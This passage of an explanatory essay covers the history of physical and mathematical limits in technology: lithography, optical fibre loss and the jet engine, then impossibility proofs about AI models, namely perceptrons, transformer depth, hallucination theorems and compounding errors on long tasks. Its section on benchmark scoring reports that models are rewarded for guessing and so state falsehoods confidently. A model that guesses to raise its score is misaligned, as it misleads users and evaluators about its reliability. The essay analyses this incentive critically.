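The change eventually came with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers began to use in mass production around 2019 for the finest layers of advanced chips. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of 193. Glass and air both absorb this light, so the machines focus it with mirrors in a vacuum. The mirrors have an aperture of 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest machines, although mirror systems once seemed limited to 0.167. With k₁ at its minimum of 0.25, the equation gives about 10 nanometres for the smaller aperture and 6 for the larger.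 A larger aperture still reduces the depth of focus, by almost two-thirds when going from 0.33 to 0.55.

The experts of 1977 were right that shorter wavelengths would eventually take over the most demanding work, but their timing was off by about three decades. An investor who had followed their schedule would have lost money even though the physics was correct.

### How much light gets through glass

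The same kind of calculation was done well for optical fibre, a thin strand of glass that carries messages as pulses of light. In the 1960s, ordinary glass absorbed far too much light for long distances, so most experts looked for alternatives.

Engineers measure the loss of light in a fibre in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB cuts the light to a tenth, and the decibels add up along the fibre. At 20 dB per kilometre, 1% of the light is left after one kilometre and 0.01% after two.

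Accounts differ on how much light the best glass lost. Kao's Nobel lecture, *Sand from Centuries Past* (2009), gives 200 dB per kilometre, while a history from the optics society Optica gives about 1,000. By the second figure, getting down to 20 dB meant cutting the loss per kilometre fifty-fold, or getting 10⁹⁸ times as much light through a kilometre of glass. Both descriptions are correct, but the first sounds like a hard engineering project and the second sounds impossible, so it helps to state a gap in units in which the causes add up, as losses do in decibels.

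Charles Kao, who worked at Standard Telecommunication Laboratories in England, identified three causes of the loss. Glass absorbs some wavelengths, impurities such as iron and copper absorb others, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter light out of the fibre. Nobody could remove the scattering altogether, because the irregularities freeze into glass as it cools, but Kao and his colleague George Hockham estimated that it could be as low as 1 dB per kilometre. Nearly all the rest of the loss came from impurities, mainly iron. Glass doesn't have to contain iron, but manufacturers had left it in because windows work well with it.

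Their 1966 paper, *Dielectric-fibre surface waveguides for optical frequencies*, also covered losses from bends and how much information a fibre could carry. Kao and Hockham predicted that glass with a loss of about 20 dB per kilometre would become available if its iron content fell to one part per million, and they called the material problem "difficult but not impossible to solve". The target came from users' needs, since at 20 dB a fibre could compete with the copper coaxial cables of the time in the distance between repeaters, the devices that boost a fading signal. It also left a generous margin above the unavoidable 1 dB loss from scattering.

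According to The Register (2016), Rudolf Kompfner of Bell Labs also knew that impurities caused the losses in glass. But he judged the technology by its current total loss, which was thousands of decibels per kilometre in the best glass available, and kept to his laboratory's work on hollow pipes for light. Kao looked for purer glass because he judged the technology by the loss that would remain once the impurities were removed.

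Kao then had to show that such glass could exist. His samples were only about 20 centimetres long, and over that length a loss of 20 dB per kilometre removes about 0.1% of the light. Reflections and dirt on the surface could easily remove ten times as much. His team built its own instruments and, in the late 1960s, measured a loss of 5 dB per kilometre in a sample of commercial fused quartz. The sample wasn't a fibre, but it proved that the target was physically possible, and by Kao's account the result changed opinion among researchers.

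The American company Corning made the fibre in 1970. Kao gives its loss as 17 dB per kilometre. Optics & Photonics News' *The Clearest Glass in the World* says that Corning announced 16, and other accounts round it to 20. Corning had to heat the finished fibre to get a loss this low, which made it too brittle for practical use. Within a few years, Corning had replaced the titanium additive in the core with germanium, which did not need this heating, and cut the loss to 4 dB per kilometre.

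### The floor of solid glass

Kanamori (2021), in *Transmission Loss of Optical Fibers; Achievements in Half a Century*, sets out the full equation for the loss. Leaving out an ultraviolet term that is negligible in practice, it is:

loss = A / wavelength⁴ + B + C + D + infrared absorption

The term with A is loss from scattering, B is loss from imperfections such as bubbles and an uneven core boundary, C is loss from impurities, and D is loss from defects in the glass.

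Scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so moving from the 0.633 microns Corning used in 1970 to 1.55 microns cuts it by a factor of about 36. Engineers couldn't use the longer wavelengths at first because traces of water in the glass absorbed them. As they removed the water, the best wavelength moved from 0.63 to 1.55 microns. Beyond that, absorption by the glass itself rises quickly. For a standard modern fibre A is about 0.93 and B about 0.015, so at 1.55 microns scattering causes a loss of 0.16 dB per kilometre, imperfections 0.015 and infrared absorption about 0.01, for a total of a little under 0.19. Kao and Hockham's floor of 1 dB was therefore too cautious, as Kao later said.

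Researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT reached a loss of 0.20 dB in 1979. *Ultimate low-loss single-mode fibre at 1.55 μm* (Miya, Terunuma and colleagues, 1979) stated that this was the ultimate lower limit for fibre made of silica, the main ingredient of glass. By 1986 another Japanese team had made a silica fibre with a loss of 0.154 dB. The limit stated in 1979 applied only to silica mixed with germanium. NTT's fibre had germanium in its core to help guide the light, and the uneven mixture caused extra scattering. The newer fibre had a core of pure silica and used fluorine in the surrounding layer to guide the light.

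Progress then slowed. The record stood at 0.1419 dB in 2017 and 0.1396 in 2024, so almost four decades of work after 1986 removed about 9% of the loss. Most of the remaining loss is scattering from variations in the density of the glass, which depend on how fast it cools. A fibre cools by thousands of degrees a second as it is drawn, which freezes in more disorder than slow cooling would. Researchers have measured an A of 0.6 in solid blocks of silica. If a fibre could match that, its loss at 1.55 microns would be roughly 0.11 dB. The usual figure of 0.14 for the limit of solid silica therefore depends partly on how the fibre is made, though manufacturers probably can't lower it much cheaply.

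Another idea was to use glasses containing fluorine, some of which stay transparent at longer infrared wavelengths, where scattering is much weaker. In theory, they could have reached losses of 0.01 or even 0.001 dB per kilometre. The best result was 0.45 dB per kilometre, over just 60 metres. As they cool, these glasses tend to form tiny crystals that scatter light. The calculation was right about A but did not adequately account for B. Actual losses in a new material can be far above the theoretical floor, because a term that was too small to matter in the old material can dominate in the new one.

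### Leaving the glass

The equation for solid glass does not apply to light that travels through air. In 2025 a team from Microsoft and the University of Southampton reported a hollow-core fibre with a loss of 0.091 dB per kilometre (Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues, *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre*). Extremely thin glass tubes surround the core and reflect the light back into it.

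| Material | Loss (dB per km) | Distance after which 1% of the light is left |
|---|---|---|
| Best glass in 1966, by Kao's figure | 200 | 100 m |
| Kao and Hockham's target | 20 | 1 km |
| NTT's fibre of 1979 | 0.20 | 100 km |
| Solid silica record of 2024 | 0.1396 | 143 km |
| Hollow-core fibre of 2025 | 0.091 | 220 km |

Measuring the loss needed care, as it had for Kao. The team's first fibre was 4 kilometres long and lost so little light that different methods gave results from 0.055 to 0.11 dB. The team then made a 15-kilometre fibre, on which the methods agreed.

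The equation for a hollow fibre's loss has different terms, which cover light leaking out between the tubes, scattering from the tubes' rough surfaces, and loss from small bends in the fibre. A wider core reduces the leakage and scattering but makes the fibre more sensitive to bends. In the team's simulations, a perfectly regular version of its fibre would lose 0.07 dB, and one with a core of 50 microns instead of about 29 would lose 0.018 dB. The wider fibre would be stiffer, with a minimum bend radius of 16 centimetres, compared with about 4 for the present design. These predictions are less certain than the measurements because they come from a model that the team fitted to its own fibres.

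Newer results are consistent with this. *Recent Progress in Development of Hollow-Core Fibers for Telecommunications and Data Transmission* (Borzycki, early 2026), a review, gives a loss of 0.05 to 0.10 dB/km for the best fibres. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) cites a minimum of 0.040 dB/km, which the Chinese manufacturer YOFC reported at a conference that year. The same paper gives 0.10 to 0.15 dB/km for fibre in production, so customers can't yet buy fibre close to the record. Microsoft already carries live traffic over more than 1,200 kilometres of hollow-core fibre.

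This hasn't changed the limit of solid silica, which still applies to nearly all the fibre in the ground. Engineers were right to rely on that limit for forty years, but it would now be wrong to call it the limit of optical fibre.

### Seeing a failure before it happens

Kao used physics to show that a failing technology could work, but physics can also predict the failure of one that works now. The historian Edward Constant called this a "presumptive anomaly" in his 1980 book on the origins of the jet engine. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the existing machines may still be improving, but scientific theory implies that they will fail under conditions users will want in future, or that a quite different machine would do much better.

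His main case was the piston engine with a propeller. The power that an aircraft needs is:

power = drag × speed / propeller efficiency

Drag grows roughly with the square of the speed, so the power needed grows with the cube, and flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. Engineers could change several terms in this equation. Designers could reduce drag by streamlining the aircraft or by flying higher, where the air is thinner, and engine builders could add power, although that usually added weight. The propeller's efficiency was harder to improve. The tip of a blade rotates as it moves forward, so it travels faster than the aircraft and approaches the speed of sound first. Shock waves then form on the blade and waste much of the engine's power.

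Few pilots had encountered this problem when engineers began work on jets, which need no propeller and keep their thrust much better at high speed. In April 1939, a German piston-engine aircraft set a world speed record, four months before the first jet aircraft flew. A forecaster who looked only at speed records would have seen no reason to change engines.

The people who backed X-ray lithography reasoned in the same way, from a working technology, a law of physics and a future requirement that the technology seemed bound to miss. But shock waves affect any propeller whose blades move fast enough through the air, whereas the aperture of 0.167 in the lithography calculation was specific to particular mirrors and one factory's tolerance for error.

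They also examined the replacement less closely than the technology they wanted to replace. X-rays have a very short wavelength, but an X-ray aligner needs a mask the same size as the finished circuit, while an optical aligner can use one five times larger and shrink the image. X-ray masks were therefore fragile and hard to make accurately, and powerful X-ray sources were almost prohibitively expensive. Optical aligners also kept improving. Engineers designed the first X-ray aligners to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 an X-ray aligner would have had to print features of about 0.1 microns to displace optics. A forecast should analyze the replacement term by term, as it does the incumbent, and estimate how far the incumbent will have improved by the time the replacement is ready.

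### Limits that fulfil themselves

By 1994 IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Henderson warns that such decisions can make a predicted limit come true. If companies believe a technology is nearly exhausted, they move money and engineers to its rival. The old technology then stops improving, so the prediction looks correct. She cites Clayton Christensen's work on disk drives, where forecasts of limits led firms to put their resources into competing technologies.

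If X-ray aligners had arrived on schedule, historians could have charted the falling wavelengths and concluded that optical lithography had reached its limit in the 1980s, as the Rayleigh criterion implied. Nobody would have known that the same light could print 0.24-micron features. The belief that optics had reached its limit did not fulfil itself, because other companies kept improving lenses and resists.

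The threat of replacement can also spur improvements in the older technology. Henderson mentions home iceboxes, which improved dramatically once electric refrigerators appeared, and gas lighting, which improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. A widespread belief that a technology is finished may therefore starve it of resources or prompt a last burst of progress, and it is hard to predict which.

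A forecaster can at least ask how hard people were trying while performance was not improving. A plateau is good evidence of a real limit if it persists through years of well-funded work by rival teams, but not if it begins when funding is withdrawn. The long plateau in silica fibre was a mixture of the two. Researchers studied scattering intensively in the 1990s and met real difficulty, but Kanamori also reports that progress sped up after 2010, when new receivers and a boom in undersea cables made small reductions in loss worth paying for.

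## What do impossibility proofs about AI systems rule out?

A calculated physical limit depends on measurements, which can be wrong. An impossibility proof is more secure, because anyone who accepts its assumptions has to accept its conclusion. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of a machine, which the machine people actually use may not fit. Critics of neural networks have cited impossibility proofs since the 1960s. Most of those proofs were correct, but people drew mistaken conclusions from them.

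Three questions help in reading any such proof.

1. Which systems does it cover? A proof about one design may not apply once someone adds a part.
2. Which inputs does it concern? A system that fails on some input may still succeed on most inputs, or on all the inputs that users send.
3. What changes would escape it? The assumptions often point to a way out, such as a longer computation, an outside source of information or permission to answer "I don't know".

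### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort pictures into two groups. Each of its detectors responded to some feature of the picture, such as a dark spot in one place. The machine multiplied each detector's output, 1 or 0, by a weight, added up the results and answered "yes" if the total exceeded a threshold. It learned by adjusting the weights after mistakes.

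Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, analysed what such a machine could do with the best possible weights. The best-known example of a task it can't do is exclusive or (XOR), where the machine has two inputs and should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so t can't be negative. With only the first input on, the answer should be "yes", so a must exceed t, and likewise b must exceed t. But then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least as large as t, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on. Since no weights and threshold meet all four conditions, no amount of training can make the machine compute XOR.

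XOR is the smallest case of parity, the task of deciding whether the number of dark pixels in a picture is odd. A blog summary, *Minsky & Papert’s “Perceptrons”* (2017), points out that a perceptron can perform any classification if it has enough detectors, although the number may be unmanageable. The impossibility results therefore depend on restricting the detectors, for example by connecting each one to only a few pixels. Under such restrictions, a perceptron can't compute parity or distinguish a connected figure from one in several pieces. For XOR, it is enough to add one detector, in effect a second layer, that responds only when both inputs are on. With a weight of −2 for this detector, weights of 1 for the inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the perceptron gets all four cases right.

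The proof covered networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, so it did not apply to networks with an extra layer. But nobody had a good way to train that layer. Rosenblatt's rule adjusted the weights between the detectors and the answer, but it did not specify how to change the detectors themselves. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a historian's term for the lagging part that holds back a whole system.

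Minsky and Papert had only an opinion about deeper networks. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, quotes their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. This is a little harsh, since they labelled it an intuition and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

Many readers missed the distinction. Research on neural networks declined, for several reasons besides the book, and symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols, became the dominant approach. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines the later standard story that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks could make no further progress and had to be abandoned. Olazaran argues that this story arose as symbolic AI became an institution with its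 own funding and authority to justify. Researchers had considerable room to interpret the proofs differently. Papert later remarked in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert) that the standard history gave him a role in a romantic story.

In the 1980s, researchers popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Multilayer networks could then learn XOR easily, and interest in neural networks revived. The theorem about single layers is still true, but a forecaster in 1970 who took it to rule out all neural networks would have been proved wrong within twenty years.

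### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists have since proved similar results about transformers, which send every token through the same fixed number of layers. To find out what this prevents transformers from computing, they compare them with circuits made of simple logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates in the longest chain between input and output.

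TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits can do many operations at once but only a fixed number in sequence. They can still add and multiply whole numbers of any length.

Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explains why a transformer that answers immediately can't do more than this. Each part of a layer can be replaced with a small block of gates of fixed depth. The block for attention, the operation in which a layer takes a weighted average of information from different tokens, needs majority gates. Since the number of layers is fixed, the stacked blocks also have a fixed depth. The argument assumes that the numbers inside the network gain digits only as fast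 as the logarithm of the input's length grows. If they don't gain digits at all, the transformer can do even less.

A shell game illustrates what a circuit of fixed depth may lack. Someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups many times. A person follows the ball one swap at a time, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. A parallel machine can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so this method eventually needs more rounds than a circuit of fixed depth can perform.

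These transformers have been proved to stay within TC0, but theorists only conjecture that the shell game lies outside it, meaning that no fixed-depth method can solve the game. They haven't proved this, and according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. The result also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't give the number of swaps at which a given model will fail. A model with many layers might handle any game a user is likely to type in.

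### Writing the steps down

A transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because it runs through its layers again for each new token. In the shell game, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power a transformer gains from a given number of intermediate steps. The table applies its results to an input of 1,000 tokens, leaving out constant factors.

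| Growth in the number of steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate steps | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithm of the input length | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to the length | 1,000 | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, such as the shell game |
| Square of the length | 1,000,000 | Deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
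| Any fixed power of the length | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if an ordinary computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the last line of the table by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so each token it writes records what the machine wrote in one step and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, looks for the last time the machine was there and reads what it wrote.

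This proof makes assumptions too. It uses an idealised form of attention, which gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest, and a slightly altered version of a standard component. The survey cites a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if they can write an unlimited number of steps.

The fixed number of layers therefore limits a model that has to answer at once, which reasoning models don't have to do. The remaining obstacle may be economic. At the rate in the table, a route-finding problem of 1,000 tokens could take a million passes through the network, while ordinary software solves it in a fraction of a second. Merrill and Sabharwal think such large numbers of passes through a big model are likely to be impractical.

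A more serious gap is that these results concern whether suitable weights exist for a transformer, not whether training will find them. Multiplication is in TC0, so a fixed number of layers doesn't rule it out in principle. Yet Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer failed to learn it until the researchers changed the training objective. Similarly, multilayer perceptrons could express XOR in 1969, but nobody had a good way to train them to do it.

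Models can also struggle to carry out a method that fits within their limits. The models in the Apple study still broke down on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contained the solution method. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the relation between worst-case theory and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. For now, an impossibility proof can show that a design will fail at a task, but a proof that the design could succeed is only weak evidence that the next model will.

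### A proof that every model must sometimes be wrong

The most widely cited proofs about LLMs concern hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or unsupported. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no LLM can ever be free of them. It uses a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Imagine a numbered list of all possible models, including every stage of their training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. Put the models' answers in a table, of which this is one corner:

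| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

We can then define the truth by going down the diagonal and reversing each answer. Model 1 answered "yes" to question 1, so the truth is "no". Model 2 answered "no" to question 2, so the truth is "yes". If the lists continue for ever, every model is wrong about at least one question. Training another model doesn't help, because the list of models already includes it.

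One error per model would hardly matter, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the argument. They define the true answer to question 50, for example, as an answer that none of the first 50 models gives to it. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every later question, and every other model also makes infinitely many errors. This requires more than two possible answers to each question, a condition that a system replying in free text meets.

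*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument, but its proof of the stronger version has a slip. They choose which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so their construction guarantees only one error per model.

They also give an argument that doesn't need an invented truth. The halting problem is to decide, for any computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a model got only finitely many cases wrong. Someone could put the correct answers to those cases in a table and use the model for everything else. The combination would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can. So any model that always answers must get infinitely many cases wrong.

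The diagonal proof applies to every computable system, whatever its design, size or training data, including pocket calculators, search engines and whatever replaces LLMs. It therefore gives no reason to prefer another kind of software to an LLM. Xu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can't make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids. This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which applies equally to aircraft autopilot software.

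The proof shows that for any list of models, someone could define a world in which they all make errors. It doesn't show that our world is like that, because facts such as the dates of battles and the boiling points of metals weren't chosen to contradict a list of language models. It also doesn't show how often users' inputs would lead to errors.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge two ways to avoid the result. First, their main theorem doesn't apply if the model gets information about the truth from something other than training examples, such as a database or a calculator. A model and a fixed database together are still a computable system, so one could invent some other truth that the pair would get wrong, but a user wants a database that is right about this world. Second, a model that replies "I don't know" isn't hallucinating.

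Xu and colleagues also list more concrete tasks on which models will fail, such as writing out every string of n letters using only a and b. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, so there are more than a billion when n is 30. A model whose running time grows as a fixed power of n can't finish this task once n is large enough, and neither can any other program with the same limit, because just writing the answer takes too long.

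### Infinitely many errors that hardly anyone meets

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many others, but users will get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

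In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a theorem. Whatever the correct answers are, and however often users ask each question, there is a training method that makes the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, provided there are enough training examples with correct answers and users' questions come from the same source as the examples. The theorem is compatible with the diagonal one because the probability of a hallucination depends on how often users ask the questions a model gets wrong, whereas the diagonal argument is only about how many such questions there are.

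Suzuki and colleagues' method is a program that memorises the answers to all sufficiently short questions and leaves the rest blank, which is no use to an engineer. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made of letters and spaces, and in the worst case the program would need an example of nearly every one. Suzuki and colleagues admit that the amount of data can be huge and explain that they only wanted to rebut the practical reading of the diagonal proof, which they do. The diagonal proof doesn't explain why a chatbot hallucinates often enough to annoy its users; the cause is its data or its algorithms. But their theorem is not evidence that a real model can reach a low error rate with a feasible amount of resources.

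The assumption that future questions resemble past ones is also open to challenge. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that the diagonal proof has little to do with hallucination as people experience it. He points out that real questions and answers have a limited length, so there are only finitely many, and that most questions have more than one acceptable answer. But he thinks hallucination is still inevitable, because a system in an open world will meet situations that its past experience doesn't cover.

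He separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this because the data are finite. In false generalisation, the model extends a pattern to a new case where it doesn't hold. Bertrand Russell's example was a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day the farmer kills it. More data can't remove this risk entirely, and a second model that looks for errors has the same problem because it also has to generalise.

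Xu also does not accept "I don't know" as a general remedy. A system that refused every question whose answer was not on record would only be looking up answers, as a database does. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never seen the question.

This is the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, and it applies to people as much as to machines. It establishes that no learner can be sure of being right about new cases, and it makes some wrong predictions inevitable. But a learner, including an AI model, can generalise without presenting its predictions as established facts. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is extending past patterns to a new day, and hasn't said anything false if the day stays dry.

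### Facts that appear only once

None of these arguments predicts how often a real model will hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) comes closer. It proves a lower bound on the rate of false statements from base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had further training. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

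Kalai and colleagues start from the fact that any language model can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid. A statement such as "Mia's birthday is 1 April" counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They showed that the model's own rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a mixture of half true statements and half plausible errors. The result requires plausible falsehoods to greatly outnumber truths and the model to be calibrated, which here means roughly that it produces statements above the threshold as often as they occur in the training text.

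Birthdays follow no pattern, so someone who has never read a person's birthday can't work it out, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. To estimate how often a model will be asked about birthdays it hasn't read, the researchers used a method that goes back to Turing. The share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next example will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people who don't appear at all. A base model imitates its training text, where such questions usually get an answer, so it answers too and should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

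The 20% is approximate because the exact theorem subtracts some correction terms. With 100 million training examples, a calibrated model is guaranteed an error rate of at least about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the corrections are larger than 20%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors. The bound is also of little use for predicting errors about famous people, because their birthdays appear many times in texts.

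Other errors come from the design of the model. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to complete "She was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He was completely out of" with "his mind". It predicts the next word only from "out of", so it gives the same answer for both sentences and is wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this problem.

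Counting letters is a more recent case. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 all ten times it was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. LLMs receive words in fragments that hide the individual letters, and spelling the word out removes this difficulty.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. Their counterexample is a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer. The bound doesn't apply to this system because it doesn't imitate the training text. Further training can also move a real model away from imitation, by teaching it to abstain where the text would have contained an answer.

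### The reward for guessing

Even if models can learn to abstain, they still make things up. Kalai and colleagues blame the way people test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so it scores better by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave only partial credit.

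Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model guesses on those 40 and gets 12 right and 28 wrong. The other abstains on them and makes no errors. Under the usual scoring, the guesser wins by 72 to 60, so a developer who chooses models by their scores will choose the one that hallucinates.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) The guesser now scores 72 − 3 × 28 = −12, and the cautious model still scores 60. Guessing is worthwhile only above the threshold, because at exactly 75% confidence the expected gain of 0.75 points equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3.

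Such a rule works only if a model can recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and there is some evidence that models can. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 gave probabilities that matched how often it was right, although the match was worse after further training. Other studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found signals of a model's accuracy in its internal activity. The explanation for why hallucinations persist is less certain than the bound for base models, because it rests on an argument about incentives. A proper test would be to change the scoring and see whether developers produce more cautious models. Caution also has a downside, since the cautious model in the example leaves 40 questions unanswered, including 12 that the other model got right.

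### Missing context and matters of taste

Some questions can't be answered from the prompt alone, however good the model is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026) tries to measure how much of the remaining error comes from this. Majumdar notes that diagonal proofs show that failures exist but not how many to expect on a given task. The paper's reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove, and it applies to every model that sees only that input, whatever its size.

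More context could remove part of the remaining uncertainty, but the other part is inherent in the task. Suppose an assistant has to pick a party venue from 16 that are equally likely to suit the client. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so the choice starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. The client's message gives the district and the budget, which leaves 4 venues and removes 2 bits. A booking calendar would show that only 2 of the 4 are free, which removes another bit. The last bit is the choice between those two, which depends on a preference the client hasn't formed yet.

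The ceiling in this example is 2/4, or 0.5. Access to the calendar raises it to 0.75, and no model can reach the last 0.25. These figures are shares of uncertainty, not success rates. The assistant would pick the right venue one time in four with only the message, and one time in two with the calendar as well.

Majumdar sorts tasks accordingly. For arithmetic and formal proofs, the input determines the answer, so the ceiling is 1. For factual questions and medical diagnosis, a search or another test can supply the missing information, so the ceiling can in principle rise to 1. For creative writing and open-ended advice, part of the gap below 1 is permanent. Majumdar also compared benchmarks on which the top models had nearly identical scores, which suggests that progress on them has stalled. Among these, the best scores were nearly perfect on mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum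 on most writing benchmarks.

This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because scores for writing depend on the judges as well as the models. It is also hard to justify calling the permanent part an error. If two venues would suit the client equally well, an assistant that names either of them hasn't made anything up. The useful part of the theory is its advice to find out what information is missing before paying for a larger model, since a larger model still can't infer the calendar if it doesn't have it.

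### Which hallucinations are permanent?

Impossibility proofs about AI systems mostly support the claim that a model can't always give the right answer. People often conflate this with the claim that the model will sometimes state a falsehood, which follows only if the model has to answer every question.

| Question | Can a system always answer correctly? | Can it avoid stating a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
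| Will this program ever stop? | No system can, for all programs | Yes, by abstaining on cases it can't settle |
| When is the birthday of someone who isn't in the training text? | Only with access to a record | Yes, by looking it up or abstaining |
| How many Ds are in this word? | Yes, by spelling it out | Yes |
| What will happen in a situation unlike any in the training data? | No | Often, by stating how uncertain it is |
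| Which of two suitable venues will the client prefer? | Not before the client decides | Yes, by offering both |

The fourth question is the hardest for engineers. A model can express doubt about a new situation only if it detects that the situation is new, and like Russell's turkey, it may have no evidence of that. Some confident errors of this kind will probably remain in any system that is useful outside a fixed set of questions. Their number depends on how often users ask about unfamiliar situations and how well the model estimates its own uncertainty. Engineers can improve those estimates.

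To judge whether a chatbot is reliable enough, a buyer therefore has to measure its error rate. Of these results, only the bound from facts seen once gives a percentage for factual errors, and it applies to base models, which few customers use. The test should use questions the buyer's own customers ask and report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. In the example of the two models, accuracy alone makes the guesser look better, at 72% against 60%, but does not show that the other 28% of its answers are false.

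## Do small errors put a ceiling on long tasks?

A chatbot that answers 99% of questions correctly may be good enough for a customer with one question. But many jobs take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Some critics conclude that LLMs will never do long tasks reliably, however good they become at short ones.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LLMs are autoregressive, the technical term for producing text one token at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, uses e for the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

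P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

### What the formula predicts

The same formula works for any chain of steps, such as the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle from Apple's study. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. Its chance of getting all 1,023 moves right for ten disks is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, and the chance falls to about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶.

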